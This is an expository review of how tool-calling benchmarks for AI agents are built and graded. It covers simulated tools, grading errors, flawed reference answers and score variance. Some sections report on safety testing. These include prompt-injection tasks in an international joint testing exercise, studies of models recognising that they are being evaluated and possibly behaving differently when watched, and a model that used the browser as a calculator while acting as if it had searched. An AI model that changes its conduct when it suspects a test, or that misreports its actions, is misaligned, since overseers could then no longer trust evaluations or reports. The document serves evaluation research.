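| Calls in the test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls, endpoints seen in training | 10.0 to 14.8 | 12.1 to 15.9 | 74.2 to 86.3 |
| Successful calls, new endpoints | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 |
| Failed calls, new endpoints | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 |

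MirrorAPI closely imitates the services it was trained on. On new services, it does very well at failed calls, perhaps because error messages are similar across services. It does much less well at successful calls, where the reply depends on data it was not trained on. GPT-4o also rated each reply out of ten for how well it followed the documentation and the request. On successful calls to new endpoints, MirrorAPI scored 6.86, while o1-preview, which was not trained for this task, scored 7.67. Benchmark builders who add a new service would therefore gain less from MirrorAPI than its average scores suggest.

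The most important test of a benchmark's simulated tools is whether agents get the same scores with them as with real ones. Guo and colleagues tested this on 158 new requests, using three models with and without the depth-first search. The scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the live services, while the scores with GPT-4o simulating the tools were much lower. So an agent can score lower just because a less faithful model is simulating its tools.

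The 158 requests include only cases in which every live service worked, and MirrorAPI doesn't imitate connection failures. Leaving out failures can change a benchmark's conclusions. On the original StableToolBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 63.0% of tasks with the depth-first search and 46.6% without it. When Guo and colleagues used a version of MirrorAPI trained on StableToolBench's recorded calls, GPT-4o solved 30.9% with the search and 32.0% without it. The models and judges differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the search no longer gave an advantage. Guo and colleagues suggest that it helped less because fewer tools failed, so there was less reason to go back and try again.

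Fidelity is also hard to measure when a language model judges it, as GPT-4o did for the ratings out of ten. *EnvSimBench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each simulated step with an answer that a program has verified.

### Turning recorded calls into code

An open benchmark can't use some live services, because they work only with a person's own account. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test agents on such services, including Slack, Instagram and the workplace software Lark. They set up test accounts, and people wrote valid calls to each tool. A language model then altered these calls so that they should fail, for example by leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit or combining contradictory values.

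The researchers ran both kinds of call on the live servers and recorded the replies. A language model then used these replies to write a Python program for each tool. Each program reads and changes an invented user's data. This approach is as repeatable as test code and saves most of the programming, although people still had to prepare the accounts and the first calls.

Wang and colleagues checked the copies on 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, 25 of which had succeeded on the real service. The copies agreed with the real service about success or failure in 94% of cases. Copies written from the documentation alone agreed in only 58%, when guessing would give about 50%. These copies rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often because the model had added restrictions that Lark doesn't have, so an agent tested on them would have lost marks for correct calls.

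This test is small and covers only one service, but the gap is large and fits the MirrorAPI results. Documentation leaves out much of how a service behaves, so simulators need recordings of real calls to be accurate.

Some simulated tools have no real counterpart. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 construct the tools for 1,072 safety scenarios. In one, an agent has to update a building permit while a fire inspection is still pending. When the agent finalised the permit, the simulated environment recorded that the status had changed and that the agent had called a forbidden tool. For a safety test like this, the environment mainly has to record the agent's actions accurately.

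### Training agents on invented replies

Simulated tools may not need to be as accurate for training as for testing. In *Democratizing Tool Learning*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in environments run entirely by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Qwen3-8B writes the tasks, simulates the user, generates the tools' replies and grades the result. The tools come from ToolBench, but only as text, so none of them has to work. As the agent improves, it gets more tools, vaguer requests and stricter criteria.

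Tang and colleagues argue that replies only have to be reasonable and consistent. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle, it makes little difference whether the reply matches the actual weather there. The agent has to learn to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and use the reply correctly.

The first results support this. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0 on BFCL's conversations before training and 7.88 after. After training, it also had the best score on five of the six groups of tasks, ahead of methods that used annotated data or environments built by proprietary models. Qwen3-8B improved on most of the tasks when it was trained in an environment that it also simulated. BFCL's conversations use test code with its own data, so at least some of what the agents learned from invented replies carried over to tools that keep track of changes.

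Still, 7.88 out of 100 is a low score, and the weather argument applies less well to payments. An agent has to learn that a payment reduces the balance and that repeating the call pays the recipient twice. Wrong replies also do more harm in a test than in training. An agent can learn from thousands of slightly wrong replies, but a single wrong reply in a benchmark can make a correct run count as a failure.

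### The international joint testing exercise

An international joint testing exercise relied entirely on synthetic tools to test the safety of AI agents. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the half of the exercise that tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. That half had 156 tasks and 132 tools in each of nine languages.

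None of the tools performed the action it was named after. Some of the tasks came from earlier safety benchmarks such as ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools. The organisers replaced the simulated tools with hand-written code because a model's replies vary, and they wanted agents to face the same conditions in every language.

The code also introduced errors. A fake GitHub search tool did not accept GitHub's own syntax, such as `user:dev_user`, which limits a search to one person's projects. Agents often used that syntax, so their knowledge of the real service counted against them. Translation caused further failures, for instance when a name was translated in the task but not in the tool.

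In a few runs, the agents noticed the simulation. One agent that was asked to create a fake identity and apply for a social security number did so, but added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". Among the English runs, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one. They attribute many of these to the design of the tools, although in some the agents seemed to become suspicious for other reasons. The counts include only agents that voiced their suspicion.

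Across languages, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller model about 23%. It would be a mistake to read these figures as the share of tasks in which the agents behaved safely. What counts as a pass depends on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | The agent refuses | The agent carries out all or part of the request |
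| The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | The malicious instruction has no effect | The agent follows the instruction at least partly, or refuses the user's request |
| The user's request is harmless but vague, or easy to carry out unsafely | The agent completes it safely or asks for clarification | The agent does something harmful, refuses, or is technically unable to complete the task |

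The pass rate in the last row counts an agent as failing if it can't operate the tools or if it does something unsafe, such as sending a password to the wrong person. Agents failed to carry out harmless tasks in about 30% of cases in English, and some of these failures were due to faulty tools or translations. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore reflect their skill with tools.

Unrealistic tools or an agent's incompetence can also raise the pass rate. Some agents copied a malicious instruction from a web page as ordinary text, without recognising that it was an instruction. This counts as a pass under the criteria in the table, but it is weak evidence that the agent would resist a more convincing attack. The organisers treated the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing methods. Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is about three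 tasks.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters less for a benchmark like BFCL, where the model is supposed to do its best, than for a test of how a model behaves when it believes the consequences are real.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests included mathematics, programming and safety scenarios. The most common clues were simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file named `solution.py`.

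A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works, so Williams and colleagues also examined the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% of runs in one group of misconduct tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Their alternative, deployment simulation, starts from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The software cuts off each conversation after a user message, and the new model writes the next response. Because the user's messages are real, all three measures of awareness, including one for reasoning about oversight in general, stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

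Tool responses remain hard to simulate because they may depend on a web page that has changed or on files that no longer exist. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They could not connect an unreleased model to live systems because it might leak data or damage files during the test.

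They therefore had GPT-5.4 play the tools in a separate study of about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could use four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a reply or reproduce a temporary outage
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

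This setup combines all four sources of replies. Its realism was measured with another model based on GPT-5.4, which was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to identify the real one. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated continuation about 50% of the time. It did so in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them.

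This is strong evidence that a language model can simulate tools realistically, even in long programming sessions. But the sessions came from the part of OpenAI's internal traffic for which the full state of the code was available, and few outside evaluators have such records. The researchers also improved the simulator's instructions over several rounds against this type of judge, so a different judge might still find signs that the tools are simulated.

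### Realistic scaffolds

Evaluators without access to such data often use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and writes the tools' replies to the model under test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of making these audits more realistic.

In the first method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of its next action, such as a tool's reply, and a copy of the model under test criticises them. The auditor revises the drafts, and the copy chooses the one that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the model under test inside real software for programming agents, such as Claude Code. The model then sees the same instructions and tool definitions as in everyday use, but the auditor still makes up the tools' replies.

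To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the model under test an audit and a record of real use, and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the share of comparisons that the audit won:

| Model under test | General audits, before and after critique refinement | Programming audits, before and after DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
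| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Both methods help, and in the programming audits they helped more together than separately. But most of the gains from DISH are small, and only those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. DISH also didn't reduce how often models said they were being tested. Authentic tool definitions are evidently not enough if the replies or the situation look artificial.

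To separate these two causes, the researchers took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate the rest. These tasks were ordinary, so only the simulated environment could reveal which sessions were audits. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked the real session more than 80% of the time, even with the better of the two methods. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 49.5%, because OpenAI gave its simulator far more information and had its judge compare only the final part of a session.

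Critique refinement made the audits more realistic, but they also kept less closely to the behaviour they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5. A realistic audit may therefore test a somewhat different behaviour from the one the evaluator intended.

### Two opposite errors

A model may believe, rightly or wrongly, that its tools are simulated or that its behaviour is being evaluated, and these two beliefs can affect its conduct differently. Suppose an agent with access to `send_payment` receives a suspicious request to transfer 4,000 euros. If it believes the bank is fake, it may make the transfer because no one would lose any money, and the test would overestimate how often it would do this with a real bank. If it believes someone is checking whether it behaves responsibly, it may refuse a transfer it would otherwise make, and the test would underestimate the danger.

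Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured the two beliefs separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They gave eight recent models 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and examined the models' written reasoning.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in less than 10%. In more than half of their runs, most of the models at least considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. This is a reasonable question because a cybersecurity exercise may well contain imitation websites. All the models except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

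Unprompted, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the task might be a test of its conduct. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and recognition when asked as probably closer to an upper bound, so the true figure may lie anywhere between the two.

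Newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their conduct was being tested, and they also took fewer actions outside the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have taken fewer harmful actions if it had believed that its tools were real.

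Models sometimes claim to be in a simulation even during real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when the model makes this claim.

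## How is a tool call marked right or wrong, and how often is the mark mistaken?

A program can judge whether a model succeeded by comparing the text of its call with a reference call, running the call and comparing the results, or inspecting the database afterwards. Evaluators can also ask another language model to judge. All of these methods sometimes mark correct work wrong or incorrect work right. In 2026, experts reviewed 496 verdicts from four well-known benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of them.

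### Structural matching

Structural matching never runs the call. BFCL uses it for most single requests, and its checker works as follows:

1. It parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure that holds the function's name and each argument's name and value but ignores spacing and punctuation.
2. It compares the function's name with the name in the reference call.
3. It checks that every required parameter is present, and rejects any argument that the reference call doesn't list.
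4. It checks that each value has the right type.
5. It looks for each value in a list of accepted values for that parameter.

*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) adds that the elements of a list must be in the right order, and that when a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole test item.

In the payment item, each required parameter would have a single accepted value, and the `note` would have to be empty or missing.

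The same call always gets the same mark, but the mark is only as good as the builders' list of correct answers. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, needed marks for a very large number of calls in order to train a program that picks the cheapest suitable model for each request. They studied calls that BFCL's checker had rejected, and found several kinds of correct call among them:

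- A book search for "haunted house" and "mystery" failed because the reference call listed the two keywords in the opposite order.
- A call without the parameter `page` failed because the reference call had `page=0`, although the tool's description gave 0 as the default.
- The date "15 June" failed because the reference call had "15th June".
- A call failed although it was identical to the reference call, because the checker didn't recognise the type `object` and stopped with an error.

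Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker and used both checkers to mark the same answers from GPT-5.3-chat. The table gives the share of answers that each one accepted:

| Collection | BFCL's checker | More tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single requests | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Hermes | 59.73% | 86.49% |
| Glaive | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM-60K | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| CONFETTI | 0.00% | 53.16% |

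BFCL's checker works reasonably well on the items it was written for, but it is close to useless on some other collections. A developer who uses it to test in-house tools could wrongly conclude that a capable model can't call them. The tolerant checker probably makes some mistakes too. It accepts a text of several words if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the reference, so it may accept some wrong values.

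### Execution matching

Execution matching runs the call and compares its result with that of the reference call. The question about the loaded die belongs to a group of BFCL items designed for this method, and its record in Inspect Evals specifies an exact match. The reference call, with `n=20`, `k=5` and `p=0.6`, returns about 0.0013. A model could instead call the function with `k=15` and `p=0.4` to compute the probability of exactly 15 rolls that are not sixes. This gives the same number, so execution matching would accept the call (rounding aside), while structural matching would reject it.

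The method requires a function that works and always returns the same result. Live web services can return different results for the same call. For these services, BFCL checks only that the call is valid and that the reply has the expected structure, according to *Reasoning through Exploration*. A call that pays the wrong amount could therefore be marked right.

Running a call does not reliably expose a mistake either. For *SPRING-5*, Huang (2026) built 20 tools and put one deliberate flaw in each tool's documentation, such as an unstated convention about what a returned number means. The weaker of two GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of 2,644 sessions. In 54% of the sessions with wrong answers, the tool rejected no calls and the model neither refused nor retried. In the records of these sessions, only the answer itself would alert an evaluator to the mistake.

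### State checks

A state check looks at what the calls have changed. EvalScope's *BFCL v3* explains that BFCL runs this check at the end of each turn in a conversation. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the program runs all the model's calls and marks the turn correct if the final state equals the state that the reference calls produce and every result of the reference calls also appears among the model's results.

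The check ignores intermediate steps, so a model can make a mistake, correct it and still be marked right. In the runs by Agarwal and colleagues, 12% to 45% of correct turns, depending on the model, included at least one failed call.

τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, also uses state checks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy. *Counsel* (2026) describes the marking: a program compares the final database with the expected one and checks whether the agent told the customer certain required facts, such as a price.

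This method can reward an agent that does nothing. Some customers ask for a refund that the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that ends every conversation immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks when the benchmark came out.

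A state check also misses violations of rules about the order of steps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 runs of the shop tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 17 runs, the agent broke the policy by looking up products before it had verified the customer's identity. Thirteen of those runs received full marks.

### Model judges

A model judge can treat "15 June" and "15th June" as the same date. It can also mark tasks that have many acceptable solutions, which is why several benchmarks built on MCP servers use one. In the default setup of LiveMCPBench, a model first lists the key points that a good solution must cover, then checks whether the agent's run covers them.

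Model judges are less dependable at checking exact values. Agarwal and colleagues tried a strong model as a judge for their project and stopped using it, partly because it often accepted calls with subtly wrong parameter values.

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese-language benchmark with 3,000 requests and 63 tools. It limits the judge's freedom by supplying the reference calls. The judge first matches the tools by exact name. For each tool that appears in both the prediction and the reference, it then decides whether the arguments mean the same thing. It may use the request to interpret the arguments, but not to add requirements.

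Three people checked 300 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% to 97% of them. They confirmed every case marked as a missing or unnecessary call, but only 88% to 93% of those marked as a wrong argument.

A judge without a reference has a harder task, because a correct value may not appear anywhere in the conversation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven judges on individual arguments. They set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of all correct values, then compared how often it accepted different kinds of correct value. When the user had not mentioned a parameter and the model correctly filled in the default from the schema, the judges accepted the value 14 to 51 percentage points less often than values visible in the conversation, even though their input included the default.

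In another test, Ma and colleagues cut the source of the correct value from the judge's input but left a wrong value visible. All four judges they tested usually scored the wrong value higher. When a separate model read the full history and wrote down the expected value for the judges, they almost always scored the correct value higher.

The judges also followed misleading evidence. Ma and colleagues showed them 59 wrong values, along with passages from the history that contained those values. Three judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while the largest, with 27 billion weights, accepted 2. These are small or medium-sized models, and the leading models may be more critical, but a judge that relies on a reference will repeat any mistake in it.

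### Abstention scoring

When no tool fits the request, a benchmark can mark the model by checking whether it made a call. PluginEval has 500 such requests. On some of them it counts any call as an error, but on the others it counts only a call to one particular tool, so a model that calls a different unsuitable tool still passes.

An abstention score means little by itself, because a model that never calls a tool gets full marks. On PluginEval as a whole, such a model would be right on 500 of 3,000 requests, or 17%. Xu and colleagues therefore report results separately for requests that need a tool and requests that don't, as well as for both together. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most requests that needed a tool, 67.6%, but made a forbidden call on 29.1% of those that didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 65.0% and made a forbidden call on 18.6%. The better choice depends on how much harm an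 unnecessary call would do.

### Five payments

The methods can give different marks even for a simple payment. Suppose again that the user asks the assistant to send 40 euros to rcp_1042, and that the bank is test code with its own database. The code converts text to numbers where it can, stores the note with each payment, and returns only "success" or an error. The state check compares the whole database, and the model judge reads the full record of the run and the reference call.

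| What the model does | Did it do the task? | Structural matching | Execution matching | State check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends `40` `EUR` to `rcp_1042` | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The same, with the `note` "Payment" | Yes | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Probably right |
| The same as the first, but writes the amount as `"40"` | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right | Probably right |
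| Sends `400` `EUR` to `rcp_1042` | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Probably wrong |
| Tries `rcp_1024`, gets an error, then makes the correct call | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Probably right |

In this example, structural matching accepts no incorrect payments but rejects three correct ones. Execution matching accepts the incorrect payment of 400 euros because the bank's reply doesn't include the amount.

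Small changes in the setup would change these verdicts. If the reply included the new balance, execution matching would catch the wrong amount. A state check that compared only the recipient and the amount would accept the extra note. A judge that read only the assistant's closing message, "I've sent the money", might well accept the 400-euro payment. If the user had said only "pay rcp_1042", abstention scoring would mark all five wrong, because the model should have asked for the amount.

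### An audit of four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) compared official verdicts with the opinions of three experts. The experts read the complete record of each run, including the request, the calls, the replies, the changes to the database and the final answer. They spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, about 11 minutes per task, and settled disagreements by discussion.

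| Benchmark | How it marks | Agent tested | Tasks | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop tasks | State check and checks on the agent's messages | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Structural matching and state checks | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
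| All four | | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

With samples of this size, each benchmark's rate is uncertain by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points either way. The gap between LiveMCPBench and τ²-bench is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between MCP-Atlas and τ²-bench could be. Of the two benchmarks that use model judges, one has the highest rate and the other the second lowest, so the audit doesn't show that marking with a model judge is generally better or worse than the other way of marking.

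Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 BFCL conversations, half of which had officially failed. In 20 of the 25 failures, the final state differed from the expected one. Some of these agents really had left out a necessary action. Others failed because of a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, and in some cases the test stopped before the agent could correct a mistake.

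In one disputed τ²-bench verdict, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the correct final state. It told the customer that the two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, or $708 together. The marking program failed the run because the agent's answer didn't contain the text "1628". The expected total of $1,628 included reservations that the customer was cancelling.

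In another case, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human colleague without using the returns tool. The expected final database was the same as the starting one, so the agent passed without doing what the customer asked. The experts counted this as a failure. But the benchmark's authors may have expected no change because they thought the return should not go through, in which case the agent could have deserved to pass.

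Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in a benchmark score, so an error rate of 18.5% doesn't mean that scores are wrong by 18.5 points. In 8 of the 11 disputed verdicts on τ²-bench, a successful run was marked as a failure, and in the other 3, an unsuccessful run was marked as a success. Correcting all 11 would raise the agent's score by only 5 tasks out of 112, or about 4.5 points.

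The audit lists the case about the flights under τ²-bench's shop tasks, but it probably comes from the airline tasks. It concerns flights, and according to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the airline tasks are the ones that require an agent to state particular facts. This casts some doubt on which tasks the 9.8% covers.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also tested only one agent on each benchmark, and a different agent might be affected by different marking errors. Data from Tool-Veritas, the benchmark they offer as an alternative, suggest that the choice of agent matters. Tool-Veritas relies mainly on state checks and uses a judge only for qualities such as clear communication. Experts agreed with 401 of its 420 verdicts and found the other 19 too strict. Of those 19, 6 concerned GPT-4o mini and none concerned Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the experts' count, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o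 mini each completed 64 of 70 tasks. Tool-Veritas gave them 62, 61 and 58, so its errors ranked three models that had done equally well.

The 95.5% agreement is higher than for any of the four audited benchmarks, but it comes from different tasks and models. The researchers are also presenting a replacement for existing benchmarks, which gives them an interest in finding fault with those benchmarks. The individual cases are still just as convincing, because readers can follow the reasoning in each. The overall rates are less certain and need to be replicated independently.

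### How much a score changes from run to run

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. They conclude that this 18.9-point spread is large enough to reorder a leaderboard.

Chance alone would produce a spread of about this size. If every task were an independent draw with a 69.4% probability of success, the standard deviation of the score would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points, and 23 such scores would span about 18 points on average. The measured standard deviation of 5.4 points is slightly higher, but an estimate from 23 runs is itself uncertain by about 0.8 points.

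This is not reassuring, because 4.7 points is the largest standard deviation that independent tasks with this average can produce. On most benchmarks, a model probably solves some tasks every time and others never, which makes its total score vary less between runs. If half of LiveMCPBench's tasks always had the same outcome, the standard deviation could be no higher than about 3.6 points. So either few tasks have a stable outcome, or something, such as a server being down, changes many outcomes in the same run.

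The reruns don't show how much of this variation comes from the judge, because each time the agent redid the tasks and the judge wrote a new list of key points for each task before giving a new verdict. To isolate the judge, evaluators would have to mark the same recorded runs several times. A better judge might reduce the variation, since the default, GPT-4.1 mini, is weaker than the one LiveMCPBench recommends.

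Scores can vary even when a program does all the marking. SPRING-5 uses fixed answers and test code that always behaves the same way. Huang compared repeated evaluations of tools whose documentation had not changed. The evaluations measured how many calls a model needs, with a penalty for wrong answers. In about one comparison in eight, the second result was at least 10% better than the first. Agarwal and colleagues found that results were more stable when structural matching was used to mark mostly single calls. Over 20 runs, between 78% and 90% of each model's results never changed.

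One run per model on LiveMCPBench isn't enough to separate models of similar strength. If two equally good models each get one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging 23 runs reduces the uncertainty of a model's score to about 1.1 points, at 23 times the cost.

### When the reference call is wrong

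A perfect checker would still give the wrong mark if the stored answer were wrong. Huang came across this problem when looking for existing benchmarks on which to test ways of improving documentation. One candidate was the part of BFCL that contains users' own requests and offers several functions. Huang took the 20 functions with the most requests, and tested two GPT-5.6 models on 323 of those requests. Neither model got 121 of them right, so Huang read all 121 and recorded what had gone wrong:

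| Cause | Requests |
|---|---|
| The description recommends a value that the parameter's type forbids | 50 |
| The model added an optional argument that the reference call doesn't list | 20 |
| The request gives a date without a year, but the reference call assumes one | 10 |
| The reference calls write similar names inconsistently | 10 |
| The reference call contains a value that the request never states | 8 |
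| The reference call needs a parameter that the schema doesn't contain | 7 |
| The reference call uses a value outside the schema's own enum | 4 |
| Other causes, including wrongly calculated dates and two wrong functions | 12 |

In the two groups listed just before "Other causes", 11 reference calls contradict the tool's own schema. For example, the reference calls for `add_postgres_server`, which connects to a database, include a `nickname` parameter that isn't in the definition the model receives. A model that follows the schema can't pass, and one whose decoding is constrained to the schema can't write the expected call at all.

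Other reference calls require the model to guess. A user asks for a music event on March 14th, and only the year 2023 counts as correct. One request needs the city written as "Vancouver" and another needs "Sydney, AU", with nothing to indicate which format to use. In the largest group, the `year` parameter of a music search is declared as a whole number, but according to its description, the model should enter "dontcare" to include all years. The model can still make a correct call by leaving the year out, which the reference call also allows, but the description doesn't mention that option.

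The 20 cases with an extra argument resemble the payment with a harmless note. In ten of them, the user asks for a therapist in a certain city, and both models add a requirement that the therapist accept insurance. This could exclude suitable therapists, but it is a much less serious mistake than searching in the wrong city.

On 78 of the 121 requests, both models wrote identical calls, which the benchmark rejected. Such agreement is a good reason to check the reference answer, although two models from the same family may also share a mistake. Huang's own checker also wrongly rejected the number 2019 where the stored answer was the text "2019", even though the schema required a number. Fixing this raised the weaker model's score from 55.1% to 59.1%.

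Reference calls written by people can be wrong too. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) has 506 test items, drawn from 109 conversations in which annotators played both the user and the assistant. The annotators entered each call through a form that checked it against the schema.

Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5 review every item, and a person then decided on each correction it proposed. They changed 71 of the reference calls, or 14%. In one, the user asks for the balance of a savings account, but the reference call has the checking account number. In another, the user wants an appointment at 4:20 p.m. Eastern time, and the reference call books it for 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20 UTC. They also clarified 86 requests, nearly all of which gave a date without a year. Altogether, they changed 138 items, or 27% of the benchmark.

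These corrections may be incomplete, because nobody rechecked the items that GPT-5 classified as correct. GPT-5 might also be biased toward answers like its own, and six of the eight models that Agarwal and colleagues later compared belong to the GPT-5 family. The results show no obvious sign of this bias, since Qwen-3.5-9B scored highest on the corrected items, but that comparison covers only 52 of them.

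The airline tasks in τ-bench have an even higher share of known problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, warns of faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. The leaderboard also offers a version with only the other 26. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists faults including wrong passenger details, dates in the past, and stored answers that break the airline's policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives examples of stored answers that break the policy, such as one that cancels a basic economy ticket when none of the conditions for cancelling is met. An agent that follows the policy fails such a task.

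Some of these disputes have no clear answer because the policy is ambiguous. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that two of the revised tasks depend on the same clause, but the stored answer allows a workaround in one and refuses it in the other. The maintainers resolved the conflict by changing the simulated customers' instructions and left the clause unchanged. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses such contradictions to test whether an agent can learn what the company wants when that differs from its written policy.

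Careful construction can keep the error rate much lower. For PluginEval, several models proposed each reference call. A program checked the proposals against the schema and ran them, and separate judges assessed the arguments and the results. If no proposal was good enough, the models tried again using the error messages. Without the judges' assessments, 78% of the calls that passed the other checks were wrong, because a valid call can run successfully and still return something irrelevant.

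Xu and colleagues then had three people check a random sample of 300 requests, and each judged between 96.3% and 96.7% of the reference answers to be valid. The uncertainty from the sample size is about 2 percentage points, and Xu and colleagues were checking their own benchmark. Their check also covered only the reference answers, whereas the experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues judged final verdicts, which can also be wrong for other reasons.

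At this rate, about 100 of PluginEval's 3,000 reference answers would be wrong. These errors matter little while the best model completes only 68% of the requests that need a tool. If two models scored 95% and 96%, the errors could easily change which one ranked first.

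## What do parameter names and types measure?

Even when the reference call and the checker are both right, a correct call doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Asked to send 40 euros with `send_payment`, one model may write 40 because it read in the description that `amount` is in euros or dollars. Another might write 40 because most fields called `amount` in its training data worked that way. Both get full marks, and their answers would differ only at a bank where `amount` is in cents and only the description gives the unit. There, the first model would write 4000, which is correct, and the second would still write 40.

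### Masking the names

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, looked for this difference in small models trained specifically for function calling. They had noticed that a model could do well on one benchmark and badly on another:

| Model | BFCL | API-Bank | Tool-Alpaca | Seal-Tools | Nexus Raven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-7B-fc | 79.4 | 72.5 | 59.0 | 76.9 | 57.5 | 69.1 |
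| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 76.6 | 68.5 | 58.0 | 92.7 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2-7B | 79.1 | 62.5 | 51.3 | 91.1 | 68.4 | 70.5 |

xLAM-7B-fc led on three benchmarks, came last on the other two and had the lowest average. Its leads on BFCL and Tool-Alpaca were only a point or less, but it trailed Granite by about 16 points on Seal-Tools and 18 on Nexus Raven. Lin and colleagues blame differences in naming style. The table can't establish this, because the benchmarks also differ in their requests, tools and marking.

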